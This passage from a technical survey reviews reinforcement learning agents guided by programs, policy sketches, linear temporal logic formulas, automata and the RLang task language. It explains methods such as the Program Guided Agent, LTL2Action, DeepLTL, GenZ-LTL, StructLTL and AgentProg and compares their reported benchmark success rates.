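The agent has a separate neural network, or sub-policy, for each name. At every step, the current sub-policy chooses either an ordinary action or STOP, which hands control to the sub-policy for the next name on the list. The names acquire meaning because tasks share them. In a Minecraft-like game, the sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood", so the first sub-policy has to do something useful for both. If two names always appeared together, the agent could divide the work between them anywhere,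 since the reward would depend only on their combined result.

Andreas and colleagues trained the sub-policies with an actor-critic method, in which a second function, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each state. For each step $i$ that sub-policy $b$ took during task $\tau$, the update to its parameters $\theta_b$ is proportional to

$$\nabla \log \pi_b(a_i|s_i)\,\left(q_i - c_\tau(s_i)\right)$$

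where $q_i$ is the return that actually followed and $c_\tau$ is the critic. If the critic expected 0.5 and the return was 0.8, the action becomes more likely. There is one sub-policy per name but one critic per task, because the same state can be worth more in one task than in another. When a single constant replaced the critics, the agent reached less than half the performance after 3 million episodes.

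The method is on-policy. It also needs a curriculum, because an untrained agent almost never completes a sketch of four or five subtasks by chance. Training starts with short sketches and adds longer ones once the agent does well on all the current tasks.

In the Minecraft-like game, the agent completed 89% of its training tasks, while a single network that received the whole sketch as input completed 49%. On two tasks left out of training, a small test, the completion rates were 77% and 1%, respectively. Both agents had the same sketches, so the difference came from how they used them. Another method, essentially a hierarchical abstract machine with a neural network for its Q-values, also did worse than the agent. Andreas and colleagues argue that such learners need strong assumptions about the reward and the state because they try to represent the values of all subtasks in all contexts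 with one Q-function.

### Programs that describe a goal

The programs in *Programmable Agents* (Denil, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2017) describe only the result, whereas a sketch gives the order of the subtasks. For example, a robot arm given the program `NEAR(HAND, AND(RED, CUBE))` must reach for a red cube. A checker with access to the true state of the simulation uses each program to compute a reward of 1 or −1.

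The agent learns a small detector for each property in the vocabulary, and the program combines the detectors' outputs. "And" multiplies two outputs $x$ and $y$, "not" gives $1-x$, and "or" gives $x+y-xy$. If a block scores 0.9 for red and 0.8 for cube, it scores 0.72 for "red and cube". These operations are differentiable, so the agent can learn the detectors from the reward alone.

Denil and colleagues used an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer. They trained agents on six of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and successful agents could reach for objects with the other three combinations. These agents could also follow programs containing "not", which never appeared in training. A standard network did no better than chance even when trained on all nine combinations. Training the programmable agents was unstable and did not always succeed, and the programs could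 not describe multi-stage procedures.

### The Program Guided Agent

Neither a sketch nor a description of a goal can express "if there is a river, build a bridge". Sun, Wu and Lim (2020), in *Program Guided Agent*, added conditions and loops. Their language has five subtasks for a Minecraft-like grid: mining a material, going to a cell, placing an item, building a bridge and selling something. It also has questions about the map and the agent's inventory, and the usual `if`, `else`, `while` and `loop`. A program might look like this:

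```
if is_there[River]:
    mine(Wood)
    build_bridge()
while env[Gold] > 0:
    mine(Gold)
```

Three modules carry it out. The interpreter is ordinary code that follows the rules of the language and keeps track of the current line. The perception module is a neural network that answers questions about the environment. The policy is another network, which chooses the moves. On a map with a river and one piece of gold, they work as follows:

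1. The interpreter reaches the `if` and asks the perception module whether there is a river.
2. The answer is "true", so the interpreter passes `mine(Wood)` to the policy, which walks to a tree and mines it.
3. The interpreter passes on `build_bridge()`, and the policy builds the bridge.
4. The interpreter asks whether any gold is left. The answer is "true", so it passes on `mine(Gold)`.
5. Once the policy has mined the gold, the interpreter asks again. The answer is now "false", and the program ends.

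The policy never receives the program itself. It receives the current subtask as ten numbers: five for the type of subtask, three for the material and two for the coordinates. A network could simply take these numbers alongside its view of the map. Sun and colleagues instead used them to adjust how the network processes the map. From the subtask $g$, a small network computes a scale $w$ and a shift $b$ for each of the policy's internal features $e$:

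$$\hat e = w(g) \odot e + b(g)$$

The operator $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its own scale. A scale near 0 switches a feature off, so the policy can ignore trees while it mines gold, for example.

Sun and colleagues trained the perception module by supervised learning, on questions with known answers. They then trained the policy with A2C, an on-policy actor-critic method, on 4,000 random programs. The agent earned a reward of 1 only when it completed a whole program. They used no explicit curriculum, but the agent could complete the simplest programs first, and what it learned from them helped with the harder ones.

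The tests used 500 new programs of similar length and 500 that were about twice as long. For comparison, Sun and colleagues trained networks that took the whole instruction as input, either as program text or as a person's translation into English. The table shows the percentage of instructions each agent completed.

| Instruction | Learner | Similar length | Longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Recurrent network | 54.9 | 32.4 |
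| English | Transformer | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| Program text | Recurrent network | 56.7 | 38.8 |
| Program text | Transformer | 49.4 | 40.9 |
| Program text | Tree-structured network | 50.1 | 42.2 |
| Program | Interpreter, with subtask as extra input | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Program | Interpreter, with scaling and shifting | 94.0 | 91.8 |

Sun and colleagues argue for programs partly because English is ambiguous. In one of their translations, "repeat 4 times" could apply to placing iron or to selling gold. But the networks did only slightly better with program text than with English, and on programs of similar length the transformer did slightly worse. Performance improved much more when ordinary code executed the program. The other networks were given the correct answers to all the perception questions, but they still had to learn from one reward at the end what each word meant and how to keep track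 of their place in the instructions. The main advantage of a program here is therefore that a computer can run it, and a reliable translator from English to programs would probably give most of the same benefit.

The interpreter is also why program length has so little effect. A longer program gives the policy more subtasks but no new kinds of subtask. On programs of double length, the agent did better than the success rate of about 88% expected from completing two ordinary programs in a row, each with a 94% chance of success. Most of its failures came when it had to go to cells or place items near the edge of the map.

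This design gives up two things that earlier interfaces offered. Andre and Russell's mail robot could discover that patrolling was a bad idea, because its reward was separate from its program. Here the agent is rewarded for completing the program, so it has no evidence that a different program would have been better. The language also checks conditions only between subtasks. A designer can write "coffee, then office" but can't add "and never a decoration", so the policy would have to learn to avoid decorations within every subtask.

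### ProTo: a transformer carries out each line

The Program Guided Agent needs separate networks for perception and action. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ProTo*, replaced both with one transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It stores a result for each line of the program as a list of numbers whose meaning it learns for itself. At each step it updates these results in three stages:

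1. It combines them with the words of the program.
2. It passes information to the current line from the earlier lines that it depends on, and blocks the rest.
3. It combines the results with the current view of the map.

The transformer then converts the current line's result into "true", "false" or an action.

ProTo learns only part of an interpreter's job. Hand-written rules determine when a line has finished and move a pointer to the next one. For example, if the transformer outputs "true" for an `if` condition, the pointer moves to the first line of that branch.

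Zhao and colleagues trained ProTo with the same reward and A2C algorithm as the Program Guided Agent. ProTo completed 97.3% of ordinary test programs, against 94.2% for the earlier system. On programs of more than 80 tokens, the rates were 91.2% and 86.1%, and on those with more than four `if` or `while` tokens, they were 95.0% and 89.7%. An ordinary transformer, which had no hand-written pointer to track its place in the program, completed 50.1%, 41.2% and 40.8% of the three groups. Merging perception and action therefore raised completion by three to five points, while both systems with a pointer beat the ordinary transformer by more than 40.

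### Someone has to write each program

A policy that can follow any program still needs a program for each task. *Program Synthesis Guided Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Environments* (Yang, Inala and colleagues, 2021) argues that writing these programs is a heavy burden on the user, who has to study each environment and work out a strategy. This is harder when part of the map is hidden, because the program then has to cover every possibility.

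Their alternative, model predictive program synthesis, asks the user only for the goal, such as "have at least one gem". The agent writes its own program in three steps:

1. A generative model looks at the visible part of the map and proposes several versions of the rest.
2. A solver searches for a program that reaches the goal in as many of these versions as possible.
3. The agent follows the program for a fixed number of steps, 20 in the crafting game, and then starts again with what it has seen since.

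Suppose the model proposes three maps. The gem is behind a stone wall in two of them and nearby in the third. "Get gem" works only in the third. A program that first makes an axe works in at least two, provided the materials are within reach, so the agent makes the axe.

Reinforcement learning trains the options that carry out each component of a program, such as "get wood". Yang and colleagues compared the full method with networks that had no program and with an agent that received a correct program for every task. The table shows the share of tasks each completed.

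| Environment | No program | Program written by the agent | Correct program supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Box-world (finding keys to open boxes) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Crafting game with a simulated four-legged robot | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The agent's own programs were nearly as useful as correct ones in the crafting games. In box-world, even correct programs helped less. Predicting hidden areas also mattered, since an agent that made the most favourable assumptions about them completed only 42% of the tasks in the crafting game.

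This only partly answers the objection. The user no longer writes a program for each task but must still define every component once per domain, including its effects. For example, the user must specify that "get wood" adds one piece of wood to the inventory and removes one from a region the agent can reach. Training also requires complete maps, both for the generative model to learn what hidden areas contain and for computing the programs used to train the options.

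### Language models that follow programs

Large language models can now write such programs from a request in ordinary language, and they already know what most of the words mean. Tian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProg*, use this to operate Android phones. Asked to complete everything on today's to-do list, the model might write:

```
Open the to-do note and record its items as {task_list}
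For each {task} in {task_list}:
    Complete {task}
```

The model then alternates between carrying out the current instruction, by writing a few lines of Python that tap, swipe or type, and choosing the next one. No fixed rule determines this choice, so the model can skip or repeat instructions. It also keeps a list of assumptions about the phone and compares them with the screen. In one test, its program for a maze was to go down as far as possible and then right, but a wall blocked the way. The agent detected that its position had not changed and found another route, which the Program Guided Agent's interpreter could not have done.

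The program also determines what stays in the model's input. AgentProg drops finished rounds of a loop but keeps variables such as the task list, so the input stays about the same size over 50 steps.

AgentProg completed 78.0% of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard benchmark, and 68.4% of 19 longer tasks. An agent that used the same main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept a written summary of each step completed 39.7% and 28.9%. The program accounts for only part of this difference, since AgentProg without its list of assumptions completed 53.9% and 35.1%. AgentProg was also slower than UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate screens. On the long tasks that both completed, AgentProg took 44 minutes on average and UI-TARS took about 5.

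Tian and colleagues built AgentProg by prompting existing models and did no reinforcement learning themselves. *RunAgent* (2026) similarly interprets plans written in ordinary language with the keywords `IF`, `GOTO` and `FORALL`. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) divides the work more like the Program Guided Agent does. A large model writes a Python script, and a small model on the user's device answers questions only where the script needs data interpreted. This system's execution loop has no reinforcement learning step either.

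Fixed programs still have advantages, even though language models can act without them. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that well-designed fixed workflows are often faster and more accurate than agents that decide each step freely, and that the cost and performance of such agents are harder to predict.

In other systems, the program itself is the policy, and no trained network is needed to carry it out. *Program Machine Policy* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combines synthesised programs with a state machine for long reinforcement learning tasks. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent studies a few demonstrations and writes a program that controls a robot through a fixed set of perception and action functions. Its programs succeeded 96.3% of the time on a simulated manipulation benchmark, compared with 89.3% for the best earlier system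 using the same language model.

Some recent work with language models does use reinforcement learning, but the papers differ in what they train. *From Search to Synthesis* (2026) uses it to train the model that writes the workflow, after supervised training has taught that model the correct syntax. *ModHarness-RL* (2026) uses it to train the agent while generated programs steer the agent. One such program checks the episode after every turn and adds advice to the agent's input when a certain condition holds.

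*Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to address bad programs. In its tests, good workflows helped language models and misleading ones hurt their performance. The paper therefore trains a model only on misleading workflows, first with successful examples and then with a reward for completing the task, whether or not the model follows the workflow. Unlike the Program Guided Agent, this model can earn reward by departing from its instructions. But a model that learned to ignore every workflow could earn the same reward, so only tests with good workflows can show whether it still follows helpful ones.

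## Policies that follow automata and temporal-logic instructions

LTL can express prohibitions such as "never a decoration", which the Program Guided Agent's language can't. Several research groups have therefore trained policies that take an LTL formula or an automaton as input. They train on many random tasks and hope that the policy will satisfy new formulas zero-shot (without further training).

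A reward machine alone doesn't make this possible, because its states have meaning only within their own task. State $u_1$ stands for "has coffee" in the office machine but could stand for "has visited A" in another, so what a network learns to do in the first $u_1$ doesn't apply to the second. In *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) write that a better input to the policy must put every task in a common form, change as the agent makes progress, and require little computation while the agent acts. Tasks that require similar behaviour should also have similar representations.

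### What has to generalise

Suppose a robot moves among coloured zones and has trained on "red then green" and "blue then cyan". It now receives "red then cyan, avoiding blue". With $r$, $c$ and $b$ for the colours, the new task is

$$\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; (r \wedge (\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; c))$$

The robot has learned to reach red, but it must not have learned that green always comes next. It has also learned to reach cyan, but only from a blue zone, and now it has to start from a red one.

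Avoiding blue is harder because entering blue has only ever helped the robot, and neither training task prohibits anything. No encoding of the formula can make up for this, so the training tasks must include things to avoid.

The robot may also have to plan ahead. Suppose there are two red zones, and the nearer one is behind a one-way door, from which the robot can reach cyan only by crossing blue. If the policy receives only the current subgoal, "reach red, avoid blue", the robot has no reason to choose the farther zone. Once it goes through the door, it can't satisfy the next subgoal, "reach cyan, avoid blue". Pursuing one subgoal at a time fails whenever how the robot completes one stage can rule out a later one.

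### LTL2Action: the remaining formula as input

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, give the policy everything that remains to be done. Like LPOPL, their agent rewrites its formula after every step by progression. The rule for "until", where $\sigma$ is the set of events that just occurred, is

$$\mathrm{prog}(\sigma,\, \varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi) = \mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \left(\mathrm{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge \varphi \,\mathsf{U}\, \psi\right)$$

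In the coloured-zone task, once the agent enters the red zone, the formula still to be satisfied is $\neg b \;\mathsf{U}\; c$. The agent earns 1 when the formula becomes true and −1 when it becomes false, and either event ends the episode.

Pairs of environment state and remaining formula form an MDP, as a reward machine's product states do. Vaezipoor and colleagues proved that the optimal policy for this MDP earns as much reward as the best policy that remembers the whole history. Their agent encodes the formula with a graph neural network, in which each operator and event is a node with its own vector. Each layer updates a node's vector using those of its neighbours. PPO trains this network together with the policy. The experiments drew on sets of up to about $10^{39}$ tasks, so the agent could train on only a tiny fraction of them.

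A small test shows why giving a policy the whole formula can help. Two rooms each contain a blue square, and one also has a red square while the other has a green one. The doors lock behind the agent. The task is "blue then red" or "blue then green", with equal probability. A policy that receives only "go to blue" succeeds half the time, while one that receives the whole formula can always choose the right room.

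Vaezipoor and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that policies with a single subgoal would generalise better, since they have less to learn, but didn't find this in their experiments. Later comparisons did, and LTL2Action came last in most of them. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, point out that the network has to learn from reward what the temporal operators mean. LTL2Action also can't learn tasks such as "visit red again and again", because the formula never becomes true.

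### Paths through an automaton

An automaton can do the work of interpreting the operators. *DeepLTL* (2024) uses one in four steps:

1. It translates the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton.
2. It searches for paths from the current automaton state to a cycle that contains an accepting state.
3. It turns each path into a sequence of subgoals, each with events to reach and events to avoid.
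4. It selects the sequence with the highest estimated value and gives it to the policy.

In the coloured-zone task, the sequence is "reach red, avoid blue" followed by "reach cyan, avoid blue". A recurrent network encodes the whole sequence, so the policy can take the later cyan goal into account when it chooses which red zone to reach. PPO trains the policy on short random sequences that gradually become harder.

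Other methods also give the policy information about later stages of the task. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) trains options that receive both the current subgoal and the list of later subgoals, and stores experience in a replay buffer. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) encodes the entire automaton with a graph network. It first trains this network in a nearly empty dummy environment, so that the network learns about automata before the agent learns to move. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) improves this pretraining and tests the encoder on automata with 11 to 20 states after training it on automata with at most 10. Policies also learned better with the new encoder.

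### One subgoal at a time, with safety constraints

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue for giving the policy less information. Their method, GenZ-LTL, extracts subgoals from an automaton as DeepLTL does, but gives the policy only the current subgoal instead of the sequence. A long task therefore contains nothing unfamiliar to the policy.

GenZ-LTL can also remove the colours from the policy's input. Suppose the robot has a separate distance sensor for each colour, and in one direction red is 4 metres away, blue 2 and green 3. If the subgoal is to reach red while avoiding blue and green, the policy receives only two distances for that direction, 4 metres to what it should reach and 2 metres to the nearest thing it should avoid. "Reach red, avoid blue" and "reach cyan, avoid yellow" are then the same problem. This works only if the sensors for different events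 are alike and the designer knows how to combine them.

GenZ-LTL treats avoidance as a hard constraint, because once the robot enters a forbidden zone, no later success can satisfy the formula. It learns one value function for reaching the subgoal and another that predicts the worst violation. A variant of PPO maximises the first while keeping the second within the safe range. Training uses single random subgoals and no curriculum. When a subgoal takes much longer than subgoals did in training, the agent switches to an alternative if the automaton has one.

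Guo and colleagues tested five methods on 16 complex formulas in two environments. LetterWorld is a 7-by-7 grid with randomly placed letters, and ZoneEnv is a continuous space with coloured zones that a robot senses by lidar. GCRL-LTL is an earlier method that also pursues single subgoals, and RAD-embeddings is the automaton encoder from 2024. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Test formulas | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL | RAD-embeddings | GenZ-LTL |
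|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from earlier work | 62 | 87 | 87 | 90 | 98 |
| LetterWorld, more complex | 24 | 65 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| ZoneEnv, from earlier work | 57 | 88 | 91 | 94 | 99 |
| ZoneEnv, more complex | 12 | 70 | 87 | 70 | 98 |

The safety constraint greatly reduced violations on tasks that never end. In one ZoneEnv task, GenZ-LTL entered a forbidden zone in 3% of runs, compared with 38% for DeepLTL.

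These tests favour a method that doesn't plan ahead, because nothing in either environment locks or disappears. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that solving subgoals greedily can miss a solution that exists. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) applies a similar decomposition to teams of three agents and also reports high success on unseen tasks with longer sequences.

### Structured LTL representations

Jackermeier and colleagues changed ZoneEnv so that planning ahead mattered. When the robot first enters a purple zone, all green zones disappear, so it has to visit green first. Their method, StructLTL, gives the policy the whole sequence of subgoals. The table shows success rates in percent on four tasks that require planning ahead.

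| Task | GenZ-LTL | DeepLTL | StructLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit purple and green | 51 | 90 | 95 |
| Visit purple or red, then green | 49 | 77 | 95 |
| Visit yellow before any red, then green; also visit purple | 25 | 58 | 84 |
| Visit red, then yellow, then green without re-entering red; also visit purple | 13 | 47 | 81 |

On five other tasks in the same environment, where the disappearing zones didn't matter, GenZ-LTL succeeded at least 92% of the time and StructLTL at least 93%. GenZ-LTL took fewer steps. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the environment contains such traps, which a designer may not know in advance.

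StructLTL also handles events that occur together. A warehouse robot can be in region B while carrying a crate and a vase, which makes three events true at once. DeepLTL learns a separate representation for every such combination. StructLTL instead describes each subgoal by the shortest Boolean formula that covers the right combinations. For example, if the events are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the combinations $\{a\}$, $\{a,b\}$, $\{a,d\}$ and $\{a,b,d\}$ become $a \wedge \neg c$. The network builds the formula's representation from those of the individual events, so what it learns about crates can help in a task with crates and vases. An attention mechanism then adjusts the current subgoal's representation based on later subgoals, giving more weight to those that come sooner.

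PPO trains StructLTL on random sequences of at most two subgoals, with a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and −1 for a violation. The agent moves to the next of seven curriculum stages when its success rate over the last 256 episodes is high enough. On five warehouse tasks with complicated combinations of events, StructLTL succeeded 84% to 97% of the time and DeepLTL 52% to 67%. In a separate test, the agents trained on combinations of at most two events and then had to achieve three at once. StructLTL succeeded 77% to 97% of the time and DeepLTL 4% to 78%.

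In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) encoded the Boolean formulas with a graph network and tested that version of the method in a chess-like environment. In the 2026 experiments, a graph network learned quickly at first but became unstable later in training.

### Semantically labelled automata

DeepLTL and StructLTL build the whole automaton and list its successful paths before the agent moves. Abate and colleagues show that this can take too long, and propose SemLTL, which builds each automaton state only when the agent reaches it.

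In SemLTL, each automaton state includes the formula that remains to be satisfied, as in LTL2Action. The formula for a recurring task, such as "visit red infinitely often", never gets shorter, so the state also includes a second formula, "eventually red", which resets and signals progress each time it becomes true. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it visits an accepting state, so it can also learn tasks that never end.

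The policy receives numbers that describe these formulas. One set uses "trueness", a rough measure of how easy a formula is to satisfy. SemLTL calculates it by treating each temporal part as a separate true-or-false variable and finding the share of assignments that make the formula true. "Eventually red, and eventually stay in yellow forever" has two parts, and only one of the four possible assignments makes both true, so its trueness is 0.25. After the robot visits red, only the second part remains and trueness rises to 0.5. The policy receives the change in trueness for each color, which is +0.25 for red and 0 for yellow. Trueness doesn't account for how the parts interact, so "eventually red and never red" also scores 0.25, although it is impossible to satisfy.

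Trueness covers only the next event. A second set of numbers measures how useful each event would be after another one. Abate and colleagues tested this second set with a robot that had to collect a parcel and then either a hammer or a wrench. Each tool was in a different room with its own parcel, and one-way conveyor belts led to the rooms. The robot succeeded only half the time without the second set, but learned the optimal policy with it.

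SemLTL trains with PPO on random formulas, starting with simple ones. The table gives success rates in percent on unseen LetterWorld tasks. A method timed out if it hadn't produced its first action within ten minutes.

| Tasks | Average automaton states | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | SemLTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tasks from earlier work | 9 | 67 | 98 | 98 |
| Alternative sequences, with different letters to avoid at each stage | 233 | 57 | Timed out | 99 |
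| Alternative sequences, with one letter to avoid throughout | 1,072 | 12 | Timed out | 91 |
| One goal, with required reactions to certain letters | 300 | 74 | Timed out | 100 |

SemLTL built fewer than seven automaton states per task on average. Its lead over LTL2Action is especially informative because, on tasks that end, both methods track the same remaining formula and differ mainly in how they encode it. LTL2Action's learned graph encoder did much worse than SemLTL's hand-designed numerical features.

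Most of these results come from two simple navigation environments. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) offer 19 variants that add moving zones, camera images, several agents and a robot arm. They compare five methods, including LTL2Action, DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL, and find that new difficulties appear as the formulas and environments become more complex.

### Automaton constrained Q-learning

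The same ideas can help an agent that has only one formula to learn. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) presents ACQL, a method that trains a new policy for each task and so doesn't generalise to unseen formulas. The policy receives the environment state, the automaton state and the positions of the current subgoals. Because ACQL is off-policy and its policy takes subgoals as input, it can learn from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay.

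A second Q-function handles safety. After each step, the automaton's current constraint gives a number $c$ that is positive if the robot is safe and negative if it isn't. The safety value of an action is the expected minimum of all future values of $c$:

$$Q^c(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{t \ge 0} c(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If these values are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.5, the minimum is −0.2, so the run is unsafe. The agent considers only actions with a positive safety value and picks the one with the highest expected reward. The constraint can change with the stage of the task, for example when a zone is forbidden only until the robot has reached its first goal.

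Manganaris and colleagues compared ACQL with CRM plus automated shaping, and with the Logical Options Framework, which learns one option per subgoal. They used three simulated robots and five tasks. When a four-legged robot had to visit two places in order, ACQL succeeded in 99% of runs, the options method in 91% and CRM in 1%. When it had to reach one place while avoiding a zone, the rates were 85%, 9% and 4%. CRM's failure may be partly due to the shaping, which had also made CRM worse in Toro Icarte and colleagues' continuous water world.

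Both of ACQL's additions were necessary. Without hindsight replay, its average success rate on the four kinds of task that end fell from 92% to 13%. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced the minimum with the usual sum of costs, success on tasks with safety constraints fell from 75% to 5%. They also trained a policy in simulation to move a robot arm to three places in a cabinet without hitting the walls or table, and the policy worked on the real arm. But ACQL's value estimates don't fully account for later subgoals, so an agent trained with it could enter the wrong room in the locked-door task.

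### Choosing tasks and environments together

A general policy needs to train on varied environments as well as varied tasks, but randomly paired tasks and environments are often impossible to solve. For example, a robot learns nothing from the task "red then cyan" on a map without cyan. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using reward machines as instructions. Its policy, trained with PPO, receives a partial view of a grid and a graph network's encoding of the current machine state. The encoding includes the conditions on the machine's transitions, so the meaning of a state carries over between tasks.

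The grids had one to six rooms with random objects, and the tasks had one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". When the researchers sampled tasks and grids independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, and an agent trained on them learned almost nothing.

Their method, ATLAS, stores pairs with high regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's current return. The best possible return is unknown, so ATLAS uses the highest return the agent has achieved on that pair. A pair that the agent has never solved therefore has little estimated regret, and ATLAS rarely selects it. By the end of training, nearly all the stored pairs were solvable. One version also edits stored pairs, such as by adding a room to the grid or a state to the machine. Even when it started with single-room grids and one-step tasks, it did about as well as the others on 150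 hand-designed test problems. Some required foresight, such as facing a square without unlocking a door that would make the task impossible.

ATLAS lost most of its advantage when the researchers used only tasks that mentioned objects present in the grid. With this much simpler change, 83.4% of random pairs were solvable, and ordinary random sampling matched ATLAS at about 92% on the test problems. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that earlier methods such as LTL2Action and DeepLTL did well with random tasks because their environments contained every object a formula could mention. Solvable pairs weren't enough for every kind of task, though, and ATLAS's success on the test problems fell by about 35% when the training tasks had several alternative routes to completion.

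## RLang: a description of the task meant for any learning algorithm

RLang, a language that researchers at Brown University introduced in 2022 and described at greater length in 2023, separates the description of a task from the method of training a policy. The designer writes down some knowledge about the task, and each learning algorithm uses the parts it can. The methods for following formulas, by contrast, each tie a task language to one way of training a policy.

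In *RLang*, Rodriguez-Sanchez, Spiegel and colleagues object to the usual practice of having the person who implements the learning algorithm also hand-code the background knowledge in the same programming language. Without a common form for such knowledge, it is hard to develop general-purpose algorithms that use it. People who use an agent but didn't write it also have no good way to add what they know, even something as simple as "don't fall into the lava".

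### An earlier language for teaching agents

Fasel, Quinlan and Stone pursued the same aim in *A Task Specification Language for Bootstrap Learning* (2009). Their language, BLTL, lets a teacher set up a lesson that an agent can practise with any reinforcement learning algorithm. The teacher uses commands to add state variables and actions, and to set the reward, the starting position and the conditions that end an episode. The teacher can also reuse a policy from an earlier lesson as an action, or recommend an action in certain states.

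The system chose the algorithm automatically. For discrete states and actions, it used R-max, which learns a model of the environment and favors actions whose results it hasn't yet learned. For continuous states, it used Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer.

In a test with toy blocks, the agent learned to build a stack in a given order about as well as it would without BLTL. The teacher then added one line offering the agent an earlier policy that could build the stack only when all the blocks were on the table. The agent learned faster, but it sometimes took apart a half-built stack so that it could use that policy.

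The other test was Keepaway, the football task that Bai and Russell later used for partial programs. A single line named a hand-coded policy as advice. BLTL doesn't specify how a learning algorithm should use advice, and this one used it in two ways. It added 10 to the reward when a keeper's action agreed with the advice and subtracted 10 otherwise. It also made the keepers follow the advice all the time at first, then less and less often, and not at all after 30 games. Games soon averaged about 15 seconds, as long as with the hand-coded policy, and eventually up to 25, among the best results reported until then.

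The bonus for agreement was not potential-based, so it could have changed which policy was best. It can't have hurt the keepers' learning much, since they ended up performing far better than the policy they were rewarded for imitating. But Fasel and colleagues show no learning curve for the same keepers without advice, so it's unclear how much of the result is due to the advice. The same line of BLTL might also have a quite different effect with another learning algorithm, because BLTL doesn't set the size of the bonus or even require one.

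### The office task in RLang

BLTL describes a whole task so that an agent can start practising. RLang assumes that the environment already exists and adds partial knowledge about it. Its main elements are:

- A factor names part of the state, such as the robot's position.
- A proposition is a condition that is true or false in each state.
- A goal is a proposition that the agent should make true.
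- A policy recommends actions in some or all states.
- An option is a policy with conditions for starting and stopping.
- An effect describes how an action changes the state, what reward it earns, or both.
- An action restriction rules out actions in certain states.

A designer could write part of the coffee task like this, in notation close to RLang's. `S` is the current state, `A` is the action, and a prime marks a value after the step. Coordinates are given as (column, row), so going north adds 1 to the row.

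```
Factor position := S[0:2]
Factor has_coffee := S[2]
Constant office_cells := [[4, 5]]
Constant decorations := [[4, 2], [6, 6]]

Proposition carrying := has_coffee == 1
Proposition office_ahead := (position + [0, 1]) in office_cells
Goal delivered := carrying and position in office_cells

Option get_coffee:
    init not carrying
        Execute walk_to_be_learned
    until carrying

Policy main:
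    if carrying and office_ahead:
        Execute north

ActionRestriction spare_decorations:
    if (position + [0, 1]) in decorations:
        Restrict north

Effect main:
    if A == north:
        position' -> position + [0, 1]
    if A == north and carrying and office_ahead:
        Reward 1
```

The program leaves a lot out. The option has no policy yet, and the restriction and the effect cover only moves north. The program is also slightly wrong, because a wall will sometimes stop the robot.

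### Functions that can return "unknown"

RLang's parser turns a program into a set of partial functions, which return "unknown" wherever the program gives no information. Suppose the robot is carrying coffee in cell (4, 4), just below the office. If it moves north, the effect gives its new position, (4, 5), and a reward of 1, but whether it still has coffee is unknown. If it moves east, all three are unknown. The main policy returns "north" in this cell and "unknown" almost everywhere else.

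"Unknown" has to be different from 0. If the robot can also enter the office from the west, that move earns 1 as well, but the program doesn't include it. An algorithm that treated the missing reward as 0 would start out with the false assumption that only the southern entrance earns a reward.

Most other languages in this field describe one part of the problem, and those that describe the dynamics usually require all of them. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare RLang with several:

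| Language | What it describes |
|---|---|
| PDDL, a standard language for automated planning | The complete dynamics of an environment |
| Policy sketches | The order of the subtasks |
| The Program Guided Agent's language | Instructions for the policy to follow |
| LTL and SPECTRL | The goal, which becomes a reward |
| RLang | Any part of the MDP, the policy or the options, as completely as the designer likes |

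Because an RLang program consists of separate parts, a designer can check in advance which agents could benefit from it. R-max can use effects because it plans with a model. PPO can use a recommended policy, but it doesn't use a model, so a program that contained only effects wouldn't help it unless someone added a planner. An agent that chooses only single actions can't use an option.

### How the knowledge entered each algorithm

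The short 2022 paper has one demonstration, which uses double DQN in the Minecraft-like game from the work on policy sketches. The program defined seven options. Three were complete and made a plank, a stick and a ladder. The other four, for collecting wood and walking to each of three workshops, had no policies specified. The agent learned these policies by trying to reach each option's stopping condition, and a second double DQN learned which option to choose. This agent learned to solve the task, unlike an ordinary double DQN agent that had only single actions.

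The comparison shows that good options help, as Sutton and colleagues had found in their four-rooms environment. It doesn't show that writing them in RLang helps, since the same options written in Python should work equally well. The program also shows how easy it is to get a condition wrong. As printed, the ladder option can start anywhere once the agent has a stick and a plank, but the agent can make things only at the right workbench. An agent that chose the option elsewhere would repeat the action "use" without effect until something outside the option stopped it.

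The 2023 paper extends the demonstrations to other kinds of algorithm. With PPO, the program supplied an advice policy, $\pi_{\text{advice}}$, which the agent mixed with its own:

$$\pi(a|s) = \beta\,\pi_{\text{advice}}(a|s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta(a|s)$$

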